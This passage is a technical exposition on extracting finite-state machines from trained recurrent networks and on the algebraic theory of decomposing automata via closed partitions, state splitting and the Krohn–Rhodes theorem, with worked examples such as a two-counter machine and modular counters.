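They then tested whether each decision mattered. Functional pruning removes the branches of a decision point one at a time, starting with the least used, and sends the machine down the most used branch. If the score holds up, the branch stays removed. Unlike the four reductions, pruning can change the machine's behaviour, so it tests what the game requires rather than what the network does.

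In all seven Atari games studied, pruning removed every decision point without lowering the score. One machine for Space Invaders went from 102 decision points to none. In Pong, a machine had been choosing between loops based on a tiny difference in the ball's position between odd and even rounds, which didn't affect play. The original policy responded to the screen, but doing so didn't improve its score.

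Pruning gave different results on control tasks with random variation. In CartPole, which requires balancing a pole on a moving cart, pruning left two decision points, which switched between pushing left and right according to the pole's speed and angle. In Lunar Lander, 184 of 195 decision points remained in one setting and 230 of 249 in the other. In random versions of the Atari games, the approach often failed to produce a readable machine because different games produced mostly different states. Danesh and colleagues could not tell whether the discrete code was inadequate or the policies really stored many separate action sequences.

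### From hidden vectors to formulas

A table with hundreds of rows is hard to understand even when it is correct. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) replaces such tables with formulas. Its method, MIPS, trains a recurrent network on a task, converts the network into a finite-state machine, and writes a short Python program that performs the same task.

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that gets every test example right, then simplifies that network's weights. If the update is linear, h(t) = W h(t−1) + V x(t) + b, the coordinates of the hidden state are arbitrary. For any invertible matrix A, a network with hidden state Ah, recurrent matrix AWA⁻¹ and input matrix AV gives the same outputs if the bias and the output layer change to match. MIPS chooses A so that each coordinate affects as few others as possible, and rounds weights that are within 0.01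 of a whole number.

One of the tasks is to output the sum of the last five numbers in a list. Leaving out the constant b, the hidden state is

h(t) = V x(t) + WV x(t−1) + W²V x(t−2) + W³V x(t−3) + W⁴V x(t−4),

since older numbers no longer matter. The inputs are whole numbers, so the hidden vectors lie on a lattice, a regular grid that may be skewed. The next step, which Michaud and colleagues call an integer autoencoder, finds this lattice and writes every hidden vector as

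h = Mk + c,

where k is a list of whole numbers. In one dimension, suppose that the hidden states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the distances between them are multiples of 1.5, so they can be written as 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS extends this search for a common divisor to several dimensions. For linear networks it can take a shortcut and read the directions of the lattice from the weights.

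Each distinct k is now a state. If the inputs come from a limited range, the result is a finite-state machine with one table for the next k and another for the output. MIPS then looks for the simplest formula that reproduces each column of the tables. For the sum of five numbers, it found

- next a = x
- next b = a
- next c = b
- next d = c
- next e = d
- output = a + b + c + d + e.

The variables hold the last five inputs, and each one reads only the variable before it. When MIPS processed the same network without simplifying the weights, it produced a program in which most variables read several others. One line was next b = b − c − d − e + x + 480, and the output was −d + 483. Complicated formulas may therefore reflect a poor choice of coordinates in a network with a simple structure.

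### Reading dependence from the formulas

Binary addition shows how formulas reveal which variables depend on which. The network reads one bit from each of two numbers at every step, starting with the lowest, and outputs one bit of the sum. Its hidden vectors form four tight clusters, which MIPS treats as the four combinations of two bits, a and b. If c and d are the input bits, the program is

- next a = b XOR c XOR d
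- next b = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0
- output = a.

XOR gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The variable b is the carry, and its formula contains only b and the inputs, so it can run as a separate two-state machine. The output bit a depends on the carry but not on its own previous value. The network has learned the usual method of adding by hand, and the machine decomposes serially, with the carry first.

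The states have the same structure. For a given input, states with the same carry b move to states that share a value of b, so grouping the states by b gives a closed partition. Grouping them by a does not, because when a is 0 and both inputs are 0, the next a is 0 or 1 depending on the carry.

This result depends on the labels. If we keep a but replace b with q = a XOR b, the four states remain distinct, but the carry becomes a XOR q, so the formulas for the next a and the next q each contain both variables. The machine still has an independent part, but the formulas no longer show it. A formula that leaves out a variable proves independence from it within the machine, but dependence in the formulas may only be the result of bad labels.

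MIPS avoids this problem by trying all 24 ways of assigning two bits to four clusters and keeping the shortest program. The number of assignments grows to 40,320 for three bits and about 21 trillion for four. MIPS can also treat clusters as bits only if the number of clusters is a power of two, which rules out the six states of the two-counter machine. It might still find the counters as a pair of whole numbers if the clusters lay on a two-by-three grid.

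Short formulas are also weak evidence of how the hidden space is laid out. Michaud and colleagues found that the clusters sometimes formed a parallelogram, with a direction for each bit, and sometimes looked more random. In the random-looking cases, the formulas show that the machine has separate variables but not that the network stores them along separate directions.

### Where MIPS succeeded and failed

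MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, where solving a task meant producing a program with 100% accuracy. Michaud and colleagues also gave GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, example inputs and outputs for each task and three attempts to write a program, and it solved 30. Both solved 19 of the same tasks. MIPS alone solved another 13, including binary addition, and GPT-4 Turbo alone solved another 11. The comparison dates from January 2024, so it doesn't show how current language models would perform.

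The success rate of 32 in 62 covers only tasks that a network had learned perfectly, because Michaud and colleagues dropped the others from the benchmark. They give two main causes for the failures. Sometimes noise or nonlinearity distorts the lattice, so a few entries in the table contain the wrong integer and no simple formula fits. This happened on the task of subtracting the absolute value of one number from that of another, although a person could guess the rule from the faulty table. In other cases, including tasks where the network must output the most frequent number seen so far, the network computes with continuous quantities and has no useful finite set of states.

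MIPS also had difficulty with counting. It solved running addition modulo 3 but failed for every modulus from 4 to 8, which suggests that it would have difficulty with larger versions of the two-counter machine.

A program can be easier to check than a network. Michaud and colleagues used the verification tool Dafny to prove that their addition program is correct for binary numbers of any length. The proof covers only the program, so the network may still fail on inputs longer than those it was tested on.

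### Building the states into training

A network can also have a discrete state from the start. Wang and Niepert (2019), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks*, added k learned vectors, called centroids, to a recurrent network. At each step the usual update produces a vector u, and the network gives each centroid sᵢ a weight

αᵢ = exp(u · sᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(u · sⱼ / τ).

The new hidden state is the weighted average Σᵢ αᵢ sᵢ. The temperature τ controls how concentrated the weights αᵢ are. When τ is small, almost all the weight goes to one centroid. Wang and Niepert proved that as τ approaches zero, a network with no memory besides its hidden state behaves exactly like a deterministic finite automaton.

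Wang and Niepert trained their networks with τ = 1, however, so the hidden state was still a mixture of centroids and the theorem applied only approximately. To extract an automaton, they assigned each step to the centroid with the largest weight and kept the most frequent transitions, much as k-means methods do. This gave the correct minimal automaton for all five Tomita languages they tried. The networks had 50 centroids but used only as many as the automaton needed. They left out the fifth and sixth Tomita languages, which had caused trouble for other methods, because an ordinary GRU did not learn the training strings perfectly within an hour.

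Making the choice of centroid sharper had a drawback. *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions* (Wang, Lawrence and Niepert, 2022) compared the mixture with two nearly discrete versions on judging whether film reviews were positive and on recognising handwritten digits from one pixel at a time. All the networks compared were LSTMs with extra connections that let the gates read the cell state, a second vector that LSTMs carry from step to step.

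| Network | Errors on film reviews | Errors on digits |
|---|---|---|
| Without centroids | 10.3% | 1.5% |
| Mixture of centroids | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| Nearly discrete, low temperature | 11.1% | 4.1% |
| Nearly discrete, random sampling | 11.0% | 6.7% |

The mixture was more accurate than the ordinary network, and the nearly discrete versions were less accurate. This is probably because the weights of a mixture can carry continuous information from step to step. An automaton that records only the centroid with the largest weight discards that information.

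An LSTM can also keep information in its cell state, because the centroids restrict only the hidden state. Wang and colleagues observed this with balanced parentheses. After training on strings with up to five levels of nesting, an ordinary LSTM made errors on 54% of strings with 20 levels, while the network with centroids made errors on only 2%. Its hidden state mostly used two centroids, one for accepting and one for rejecting, and its cell state held the number of open parentheses. This count helped the network handle deeper nesting, but an automaton built from the centroids would not include it, even though the network relies mostly on it.

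### Training networks to yield transducers

*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* describes a method that changes the network's training but still finds the states by clustering. A finite-state transducer is an automaton that writes output as it reads. The tasks were to inflect words, convert spelling to pronunciation, and modernise historical spellings.

The researchers used Elman networks because an LSTM's memory makes extraction harder. They changed the usual training in two ways. First, they aligned each input with its output and trained the network as a transducer, to predict an output symbol at every step from the current hidden state and the next input symbol. Second, they penalized the spectral norm of the weight matrices that update the hidden state. A matrix's spectral norm is the most it can stretch a vector, so a small norm keeps nearby hidden states close together. It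 also makes the network more likely to settle at fixed points.

After training, they collected hidden vectors from the training inputs and from artificial inputs that covered more of the possible transitions. They grouped the vectors with k-means and split any cluster with conflicting transitions, provided that each conflict occurred often enough. On unseen words, the transducers got these shares of outputs exactly right:

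| Task | Datasets | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 22 | 38% | 80% | 99% |
| Spelling to pronunciation | 15 | 6% | 28% | 60% |
| Historical spelling | 7 | 21% | 51% | 80% |

The method beat two older algorithms that learn transducers directly from examples on 21 of the 22 inflection datasets and all the pronunciation datasets, but on only four of the seven historical spelling datasets. Pronunciation is hard for a network that reads from left to right because the sound of a letter can depend on what comes later. The c in "cat" sounds different from the c in "cent", but the network must output a sound before it reads the next letter.

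It is unclear how much the changes to training helped. On the four datasets where the researchers compared training objectives, predicting output symbols had no consistent advantage over classifying strings as right or wrong. They say the spectral penalty made extraction more robust, but none of their published ablations, which each remove one part of the method, removes the penalty. The extracted transducers were also large. The one for Cebuano had 280 states, while one written by a human expert had 30 states and the same accuracy of 86.5%.

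All these scores measure accuracy, not fidelity, so a wrong output could come from either the network or the extraction. This matters little if the network is only a means of building a transducer, the engineering use that Kolen exempted from his objection. But someone who wants to explain a network already in use cannot retrain it with a penalty or a set of centroids and assume the new network works the same way, because the retraining may have created the states that the extraction finds.

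## Closed partitions and the exact test for independent parts

Formulas can hide an independent part if the variables are badly chosen, as the carry in binary addition showed. An older algebraic theory avoids this by working directly from the transition table, whatever the states are called. Juris Hartmanis introduced the theory in 1960, and he and Richard Stearns expanded it into a book in 1966. In *Decompositions of Finite Automata* (1963), Yoeli credits Hartmanis with establishing it by extending known results about abstract algebras to finite machines.

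### The substitution property

Let π be a partition of a machine's states, and write s ≡ t (π) if s and t are in the same block. The partition has the substitution property if, for all states s and t and every input symbol x,

s ≡ t (π) implies δ(s, x) ≡ δ(t, x) (π).

Partitions with this property are called closed partitions. Yoeli calls them admissible, and algebraists call the corresponding relation a congruence. The condition is stated for single symbols, but it extends to strings because states that share a block after one symbol also share a block after the next.

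The blocks of a closed partition can serve as the states of a smaller machine, the quotient machine. On symbol x, it moves from block B to the block that contains the x-successors of the states in B. The substitution property guarantees that these successors all lie in one block. If the quotient machine starts in B and the original machine starts in a state of B, then after any string the original machine's state is in the block that the quotient machine has reached. The quotient machine can therefore run without information about which state in the block the original machine is in.

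In the two-counter machine, the blocks {P, R, T} and {Q, S, U} form a closed partition because the symbol a takes every state to the other block and b keeps every state in its own block. The quotient machine is the parity counter for a. A transition conflict during extraction, such as the one between R and T on the coarse grid, violates the substitution property.

Two partitions are closed in every machine. One, usually written 0, puts each state in its own block, and the other, usually written 1, puts all the states in a single block. They are trivial because the first gives back the original machine and the second gives a machine with one state.

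### Products, sums and the lattice

Two partitions π and ρ of the same set of states have a product, π · ρ, and a sum, π + ρ. Two states share a block of the product if they share a block of π and a block of ρ. They share a block of the sum if a chain of states links them, with each neighbouring pair in the chain sharing a block of π or a block of ρ.

In *Generalized Decomposition Theory of Finite Sequential Machines*, Curtis (1967) illustrates the product with two partitions of five states, the partition {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} and the partition {1, 3, 4}, {2, 5}. Only 1 and 3 share a block in both, so the product is {1, 3}, {2}, {4}, {5}. The sum is a single block, because 4 is with 5 in the first partition, 5 is with 2 in the second, and 2 is with 1 and 3 in the first.

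Someone who knows the current blocks of π and ρ can work out the block of π · ρ. The block of π + ρ is what they could work out from either one alone.

If π and ρ are closed, so are their product and sum. If states s and t share a block in both partitions, their successors on any symbol do too, so the product is closed. If s and t share a block of the sum, they are connected by a chain of states in which neighbours share a block of π or ρ. Applying the symbol to every state in the chain preserves this property, so the new chain connects the successors of s and t, and the sum is closed.

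A partition is finer than another if each of its blocks lies inside a block of the other. The product of two closed partitions is the coarsest closed partition at least as fine as both, and their sum is the finest closed partition at least as coarse as both. The closed partitions therefore form a lattice. The two-counter machine has four closed partitions: 0, the partition by i, the partition by j, and 1.

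### When a machine splits in parallel

A parallel decomposition replaces a machine with two component machines that read the same input. Each state of the original corresponds to a pair of states, one from each component, and different states correspond to different pairs. If the components start in the pair for the original's start state, then after reading any string they must be in the pair for the state the original reaches on that string. The decomposition is nontrivial if each component has fewer states than the original.

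Gaži and Rovan (2007), in *Assisted Problem Solving and Decompositions of Finite Automata*, state Hartmanis and Stearns's theorem for DFAs. A machine has a nontrivial parallel decomposition exactly when it has two nontrivial closed partitions π and ρ with

π · ρ = 0.

The proof that such partitions are enough uses their two quotient machines and matches each state of the original machine with its pair of blocks. No two states have the same pair, because the partitions' product is 0. Each quotient machine moves to the correct block on every symbol, so the pair always identifies the original's current state. Both machines are smaller than the original because neither partition is 0.

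The converse starts from a parallel decomposition into two smaller machines. Two states are in the same block of π if they correspond to the same state of the first machine, and in the same block of ρ if they correspond to the same state of the second. Each smaller machine's next state depends only on its own state and the symbol, so both partitions are closed. Their product is 0 because different states correspond to different pairs. Neither partition is 0, because each smaller machine has fewer states than the original. Neither is 1, because the product would then equal the other partition, which is not 0.

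The theorem concerns only states, but a DFA also has to accept or reject. The pair of states always determines which, since it identifies the original state. Gaži and Rovan also consider a stricter requirement, that the original accepts exactly when both parts accept. The two-counter machine meets it because its accepting state P is the only state in both {P, R, T} and {P, S}. Gaži and Rovan also give a language for which the states decompose but this requirement fails. A string belongs to it if the number of a's modulo 3 and the number of b's modulo 5 are 0 and 0, or 2 and 4. The states decompose into two counters that update separately, one for each letter. To accept every string in the language, the first counter would have to accept at 0 and 2 and the second at 0 and 4, but then both would also accept when the remainders are 0 and 4, which the language excludes.

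### When it splits only in series

In a serial decomposition, the first machine runs by itself, and the second reads both the input and the first machine's current state. A machine has a nontrivial serial decomposition if and only if it has at least one nontrivial closed partition.

The first machine is the quotient machine of the closed partition π. For the second, the states within each block are numbered from 1 upwards. If the largest block has m states, the second machine has m states, one for each number. The current block and number identify one state of the original machine. The transition table gives that state's successor, and the second machine moves to the successor's number. If a block and number match no state, the second machine can do anything. The first machine has fewer states than the original because π is not 0, and the second has fewer because π is not 1.

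For the other direction, we group the original states by the first machine's state. This partition is closed because the first machine's next state does not depend on the second machine's state. The partition is not 0, because the first machine has fewer states than the original. It is not 1, because the second machine would then have to distinguish all the original states by itself, and it has too few states to do so.

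Zimmermann (2020), in *On Krohn-Rhodes Theory for Semiautomata*, proves the first direction in much the same way and points out when the chain becomes a parallel decomposition. The numbering also partitions the states, with all the 1s in one block, all the 2s in another, and so on. If that partition is closed too, the second machine's next number does not depend on the current block, so the second machine does not need to read the first.

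Curtis describes such dependence with partition pairs. Two partitions π and π′ form a pair if every symbol moves all the states in each block of π into a single block of π′. The block of π and the symbol then determine the next block of π′. A partition is closed if it forms a pair with itself. If the two-counter machine's rules change so that b advances j only when i is 0, the partition by j is no longer closed, but the partition by i still is. The changed machine therefore decomposes serially, with the parity counter first.

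Both theorems require each original state to match exactly one combination of smaller states. Steinby (1973) observes in *On Pair Algebras and State-Information in Automata* that partitions are quite satisfactory under this restriction. Allowing one state to have several counterparts, a technique called state splitting, makes other decompositions possible.

### Merging pairs of states

A closed partition that merges any states at all must merge at least one pair. An algorithm can therefore start with each pair in turn and find the finest closed partition that puts those two states together:

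1. Put the two states in one block and every other state in a block of its own.
2. For each symbol, look up the successors of two merged states. If the successors are in different blocks, merge those blocks.
3. Repeat until no symbol forces another merger.
4. After doing this for every pair, add the resulting partitions together in all possible combinations.

Steps 2 and 3 make only unavoidable mergers, so the partition they produce for each pair is as fine as possible. Step 4 finds all the remaining closed partitions except 0, because any closed partition other than 0 is the sum of the partitions generated by the pairs inside its blocks.

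The six unlabelled states of the two-counter machine give 15 pairs. Start with P and S. The symbol a takes P to S and S to P, so it forces no merger. The symbol b takes them to R and U, which must therefore merge. From R and U, b leads to T and Q, which must merge too, and from T and Q it leads back to P and S. The symbol a only swaps the states in each of these blocks, so the process stops with

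{P, S}, {R, U}, {Q, T}.

Merging P and R first gives a different result. The symbol a then forces S and U to merge, and b forces R and T to merge. Repeating the step for these pairs adds Q to the block with S and U, and the process stops with the blocks {P, R, T} and {Q, S, U}.

If the starting pair is P and U, these states lead to S and R on a, and to R and Q on b. Each of these pairs must share a block, so the blocks are {P, U}, {Q, R, S} and {T}. S and R lead to U and T on b, which adds T to the first block. R and Q lead to T and S on b, which joins the two remaining blocks into one.

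All the other pairs behave like one of these three:

| Starting pairs | Number of pairs | Resulting partition |
|---|---|---|
| PS, RU, QT | 3 | {P, S}, {R, U}, {Q, T} |
| PR, PT, RT, QS, QU, SU | 6 | {P, R, T}, {Q, S, U} |
| PQ, PU, QR, RS, ST, TU | 6 | One block |

The sum of the two nontrivial partitions has a single block, so there are no other nontrivial closed partitions. Their product is 0 because no two states share a block in both, so the machine has a parallel decomposition. One quotient machine has two states and switches between them on a, and the other has three states and cycles through them on b. An observer who starts with the arbitrary state names P to U can therefore recover both counters, and there is no alternative pair of nontrivial parts.

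### Counters modulo four and five

A counter modulo four has the states 0, 1, 2 and 3, and its only symbol adds one. Merging 0 and 2 forces 1 and 3 to merge, which in turn requires 2 and 0 to be together, as they already are. This gives the partition {0, 2}, {1, 3}, and merging 1 and 3 first gives the same one. The other four pairs are neighbours in the cycle, and merging any of them puts all the states in one block. For example, merging 0 and 1 forces 1 and 2 together, then 2 and 3.

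The counter thus has only one nontrivial closed partition, so it decomposes serially but not in parallel. A parallel decomposition needs two nontrivial closed partitions whose product is 0, and the product of this partition with itself is the same partition. In the serial decomposition, the first machine records whether the count is odd. The second can record whether the count is at least two, which is the higher binary digit of the count. That digit changes when the lower digit goes from 1 to 0, so the second machine has to read the first to detect the carry. Numbering the states in each block differently would change when the second machine flips, but no numbering could remove the dependence.

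A counter modulo five has ten pairs of states, and each pair generates the one-block partition. For example, if the process merges 0 and 2, it must also merge 2 with 4, 4 with 1, and 1 with 3, which puts all five states in one block. The machine therefore has no nontrivial closed partition, so it does not decompose in parallel or in series.

These results follow the rule that the closed partitions of a counter modulo n correspond to the divisors of n. The rule holds because merging two states that differ by d merges all states that differ by a multiple of the greatest common divisor of d and n. Zimmermann proves one direction more generally. In a machine whose states and inputs are the elements of a finite group, each subgroup divides the states into blocks, called cosets, that form a closed partition.

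The rule also shows that independent parts do not need separate input symbols. A counter modulo six has closed partitions by remainder modulo two and by remainder modulo three, with product 0. It therefore splits into two counters that advance on the same symbol. The following table compares the machines, including the two-counter machine with the changed rule for b:

| Machine | States | Nontrivial closed partitions | Decomposition |
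|---|---|---|---|
| Two-counter machine | 6 | 2 | Parallel, with 2 and 3 states |
| Two-counter machine with conditional b | 6 | 1 | Serial only |
| Counter modulo four | 4 | 1 | Serial only |
| Counter modulo five | 5 | 0 | None |
| Counter modulo six | 6 | 2 | Parallel, with 2 and 3 states |

### Decompositions with little value

A nontrivial parallel decomposition may still be useless, because the definition only requires each part to be smaller than the original. The four-state binary addition machine that Michaud and colleagues extracted is an example. Its next state depends only on the carry and the two input bits, so two states with the same carry have identical successors, and merging just those two gives a closed partition. There is one such pair for each carry value, and the product of the two resulting partitions is the partition 0, so the theorem gives a parallel decomposition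 into two three-state machines.

Neither of these parts needs the other's state as input, because each contains its own copy of the carry. The sum of the two partitions shows this duplication. Here the sum is the partition by carry, so either part alone determines the carry. When the sum is 1, as in the two-counter machine, no closed partition except 1 is coarser than both, and the parts do not duplicate a smaller machine. A search for separate factors should therefore look for two closed partitions with product 0 and sum 1.

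Yoeli gives a stronger condition, under which the original machine is exactly the direct product of its parts. The product of the partitions must be 0, and their block counts must multiply to the number of states. Every combination of the parts' states then corresponds to a state of the original. The two-counter machine also satisfies this condition, since 2 × 3 = 6.

Even an exact direct product may not be unique. The automaton for the fifth Tomita language has three nontrivial closed partitions, because its states can be grouped by the parity of the number of a's, the number of b's, or the length of the string. Any two of these partitions have product 0 and sum 1. It is therefore correct to describe the automaton as combining the parities of the a's and the b's, or those of the a's and the length, so the test cannot determine which pair of parities a network stores. Only the hidden vectors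 could provide evidence about that.

The problem is worse for a machine that only remembers the last symbol it read. Each symbol sends all the states to a single state, so every partition of the states is closed. If the alphabet has 20 symbols, any assignment of different five-digit binary codes to them splits the machine into five independent two-state machines, one for each digit. Zimmermann proves a similar result for all reset machines, in which each symbol either leaves every state unchanged or sends them all to one state. Finding independent parts in such a machine therefore reveals little about how it works.

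### Cost and the size of the lattice

Let n be the number of states and k the number of symbols. Each merger reduces the number of blocks by one, so a starting pair can cause at most n − 1 mergers. After each merger, the algorithm only needs to compare the successors of one pair of states for each symbol, because chains of merged pairs link the other states in the block. One starting pair therefore needs at most k(n − 1) comparisons, and all n(n − 1)/2 pairs together need at most about kn³/2. The two-counter machine needs at most 150 comparisons. The machine with ten parities, which has 1,024 states and ten symbols, needs at most about 5.4 billion, which is feasible on an ordinary computer.

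Similar results exist for general algebras. *Computing congruences efficiently* (Freese, 2008) describes a linear-time algorithm for finding the congruence generated by one pair of elements. The theorem applies to algebras with operations that combine at least two elements, so it does not directly cover automata, whose symbols act on one state at a time. *Computational complexity of some problems involving congruences on algebras* (Bergman and Slutzki, 2002) shows that generating a congruence from a set of pairs is complete for nondeterministic logarithmic space, a class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Also complete for this class is deciding whether an algebra has no nontrivial congruence, which for an automaton would rule out a serial decomposition.

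The sums in step 4 can make the full lattice very large. For the machine that stores the most recent of 20 possible symbols, the lattice contains all of the roughly 52 trillion partitions of 20 states. The ten-parity machine has about 230 million closed partitions, although its 523,776 pairs of states generate only 1,023 different ones. *Closed Partition Lattice and Machine Decomposition* (2002) presents algorithms for constructing the lattice that its abstract describes as efficient, but no algorithm can list 52 trillion partitions quickly.

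The closed partitions generated by single pairs of states are enough to decide whether a parallel decomposition exists, so the full lattice is not needed. Such a partition is minimal if the only finer closed partition is 0. If there are at least two minimal partitions, the product of any two is closed and finer than both, so it must be 0, and the machine decomposes in parallel. If there is only one, every closed partition other than 0 is at least as coarse as it, so no two of them have product 0, and the machine does not decompose in parallel.

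But the minimal partitions usually give poor parts. In the ten-parity machine, each has 512 blocks, and two of them give a pair of 512-state machines that store mostly the same information. Finding the ten two-state machines requires coarser partitions. One way is to choose two states to keep apart and keep adding pair-generated partitions as long as the sum does not join those two. In the ten-parity machine, this always ends with two blocks. *Fast Algorithms for Finding a Subdirect Decomposition and Interesting Congruences* addresses the general problem of finding a set of congruences that together determine every element, and also reduces it to a problem about one pair of elements at a time. A set with fewer congruences than the algebra has elements is always enough.

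*Methods based on decomposition and partitioning of FSMs*, an overview of machine design, says that such decompositions are very laborious to find and that nontrivial ones are rare in industrial machines. The labor is more a problem for searching the whole lattice than for the pair test. The rarity of nontrivial decompositions may matter for extraction, because finding independent parts in small test machines built from counters gives little reason to expect them in networks trained on practical tasks.

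### Independent updates and correlated states

In this theory, two parts are independent if neither part's update uses the other's state. They may still be statistically dependent, meaning that knowing one part's current state can give information about the other's.

Parts that update independently can be correlated because they read the same input. Suppose the two-counter machine reads a random string of length two. The string aa leads to i = 0 and j = 0, both ab and ba lead to i = 1 and j = 1, and bb leads to i = 0 and j = 2. After these strings, j determines i, although neither counter reads the other. On long random strings, this correlation fades and all six states become almost equally likely.

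In other machines, the correlation never fades. Consider a machine that reads the symbols a, b and c and stores the last one. It decomposes into a part that records whether the last symbol was a and a part that records whether it was b. If the symbols are random and equally likely, each part records a yes a third of the time. If the parts were statistically independent, both would record a yes at the same time a ninth of the time, but this never happens.

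Two parts of a state can also be statistically independent even if one part's update depends on the other. For example, the counter modulo four can be given a second symbol, which leaves the count unchanged. After a long random string of the two symbols, all four counts are almost equally likely, so the lower binary digit gives almost no information about the higher one. But the higher digit's update depends on the lower digit, because the higher digit changes only when the counter carries.

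Whether two features of a network's hidden state are correlated therefore does not show whether one affects the other's update. Testing whether j updates independently of i requires comparing two states with the same j and different i, and checking that every symbol gives them the same next j. The substitution property requires this to hold for every such pair, including pairs that rarely occur in the data.

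## Decompositions that closed partitions miss

A machine with no useful closed partition may still be built from smaller parts if state splitting gives some of its states several counterparts.

### Splitting a state

A counter that stays between 0 and 2 has no nontrivial closed partition. The symbol a adds one unless the count is already 2, and b subtracts one unless it is already 0. Merging 0 with either 1 or 2 forces 1 and 2 to merge, because a takes both pairs to 1 and 2. Merging 1 and 2 forces 0 and 1 to merge, because b takes 1 to 0 and 2 to 1. Merging any two counts therefore puts all three in one block.

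Now replace the count 1 with two states, according to whether an a or a b led to it:

| State | After a | After b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (from a) | 0 |
| 1 (from b) | 2 | 0 |
| 1 (from a) | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 (from b) |

This four-state machine gives the same counts as the original, but it has a closed partition, with the top two rows as one block and the bottom two as the other. Every state moves to the bottom block on a and to the top block on b, so the quotient machine stores only the last symbol. A second two-state machine stores a bit r, and the count is r, plus one if the last symbol was an a. Two consecutive a's set r to 1, two consecutive b's set it to 0, and otherwise r stays the same. The bounded counter is therefore a serial combination of two two-state machines.

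Minimisation merges the two copies of 1 because they have the same successors, and this removes the closed partition. Extraction methods that end with minimisation can therefore erase a decomposition that the larger automaton had.

Curtis describes a version of state splitting in which every copy goes where the original state went, and an arrow that led to the original can lead to any copy. In his example, he splits one state of a seven-state machine in two. Five arrows can then lead to either copy, which gives 32 ways to direct them.

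Trying every possible split is impractical, so Curtis looks for groups of states that may overlap. In the bounded counter, the groups {0, 1} and {1, 2} share the count 1. The symbol a takes both groups into {1, 2}, and b takes both into {0, 1}, so the shared count is the one to split. Zimmermann proves that whenever every symbol takes each group into a single group, a machine that tracks the group can run first, followed by a machine with as many states as the largest group. Curtis also warns that different groupings can require different splits of the same state, in which case the resulting parts cannot be combined.

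Curtis allows the smaller machines to read each other's states in a loop. Without limits on which machines can read which, decomposition becomes trivial. Any machine with at least three states has two partitions that each have fewer blocks than the machine has states and whose product is 0. The states of the two corresponding parts together determine the original state, so if each part can read the other's state, each has enough information to compute its own next state. Small parts are therefore informative only if there are limits on what they can read.

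### Splitting the language

Another approach is to decompose the language that a machine accepts. An example is the language of strings that contain neither aa nor bb. A three-state machine can check for aa, with one state for when the last symbol was an a, one for when it was not, and a sink. A similar machine can check for bb. A string is in the language exactly when both machines accept it.

The minimal automaton has four states: the start state, one for each possible last symbol, and a sink. The pair test finds only one nontrivial closed partition, which separates the start state from the other three. The automaton therefore has no parallel decomposition, and its only independent part is a machine that records whether any symbol has been read.

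Together, the two checkers can reach eight pairs of states, and in five of these at least one checker is in its sink. The minimal automaton merges all five into a single sink, because a string that contains aa or bb is rejected whatever else it contains. A network could learn the two rules separately and keep tracking both after one is broken, but its minimal automaton would not show this.

Orna Kupferman and Jonathan Mosheiff call a regular language composite if it is the intersection of languages accepted by DFAs that are each smaller than its minimal DFA, and prime otherwise. The two-counter machine's language is composite because the machine accepts exactly when both of its counters accept.

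A prime language can still have a machine that decomposes after a state is split. Suppose that the bounded counter starts at 0 and accepts only at 2. If its language were composite, it would be the intersection of languages recognized by smaller DFAs, each with at most two states. Each of these DFAs would have to accept every string in the language, including aaa. But in a two-state machine, aaa always has the same effect as a. If a swaps the states, two of the three swaps cancel out, and if a does anything else, repeating it changes nothing. Each DFA would therefore accept a, and so would their intersection, although the count after a is only 1. The language is therefore prime, even though two two-state machines in series can track the count.

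### The Krohn–Rhodes theorem

If states can be split freely, every finite automaton has a serial decomposition into very simple parts. Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes announced this result in 1962 and published it in 1965. It uses these terms:

- A cascade product is a chain of machines in which each machine reads the input and the current states of all the machines before it.
- A permutation symbol takes different states to different states, so its effect can be undone.
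- A reset symbol takes every state to the same state, so it erases what the machine knew.
- A flip-flop is a two-state machine with a reset to each state and a symbol that changes nothing. It stores one bit.
- A group is a collection of reversible operations that contains the inverse of each operation and the result of doing any two in turn. If all of a machine's symbols are permutations, the effects of its input strings form a group.
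- A simple group is one that cannot be broken down into a smaller group and a quotient group, much as a prime number cannot be factored. The group of a counter modulo a prime is simple. The smallest simple group of any other kind has 60 elements, the rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce.

By the theorem, a cascade of flip-flops and machines with simple groups can simulate any finite automaton. Each state of the automaton matches one or more states of the cascade, and matching states still match after both machines read the same symbol.

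For a machine with n states, Zimmermann's proof starts with the n overlapping sets that each leave out one state. A permutation symbol rearranges these sets. Any other symbol fails to reach at least one state, so it sends every state into the set that leaves out that one, which makes it a reset. The first machine in the cascade therefore records one state that the original cannot be in. In the bounded counter, the count cannot be 0 after an a or 2 after a b, so this machine records the last symbol, as before.

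A second machine with n − 1 states then identifies the current state within the set. Repeating the construction on this machine, and then on each remainder, gives at most n − 1 machines in which every symbol acts as a permutation or a reset. Each of these can be replaced by a machine whose symbols all act as permutations, followed by flip-flops. The permutation machines can then be decomposed further until their groups are simple.

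These parts are simpler than the original, but they need not have fewer states. Zimmermann gives a five-state example in which a cycles through all the states, so there is no nontrivial closed partition, and b never leads to state 1. The first machine in the cascade also has five states, with a cycling through them and b acting as a reset. In general, his construction can need up to n! combinations of states, or 120 for a five-state machine. A decomposition can also need many machines. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, use one that may need 2^n machines for n states. They conjecture that this number can be reduced to at most linear in n, and Zimmermann's limit of n − 1 suggests that they are right.

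Every automaton has such a cascade, even one with a randomly filled transition table, so finding one is not evidence that a network has independent parts. The list of components doesn't help much either, because automata with the same components can differ in whether they split in parallel. The fifth Tomita automaton and the counter modulo four both decompose into two parity counters, but only the Tomita automaton splits in parallel.

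The components of a decomposition may also have no counterpart in the mechanism. *Effective Theories for Circuits and Automata* (DeDeo, 2011) describes a register that holds two bits. At each step, the register drops the older bit and appends the XOR of the two it held. Starting from 01, it goes to 11, then 10, then back to 01. Its algebra therefore contains a counter modulo three, although the circuit has only two bits and an XOR gate.

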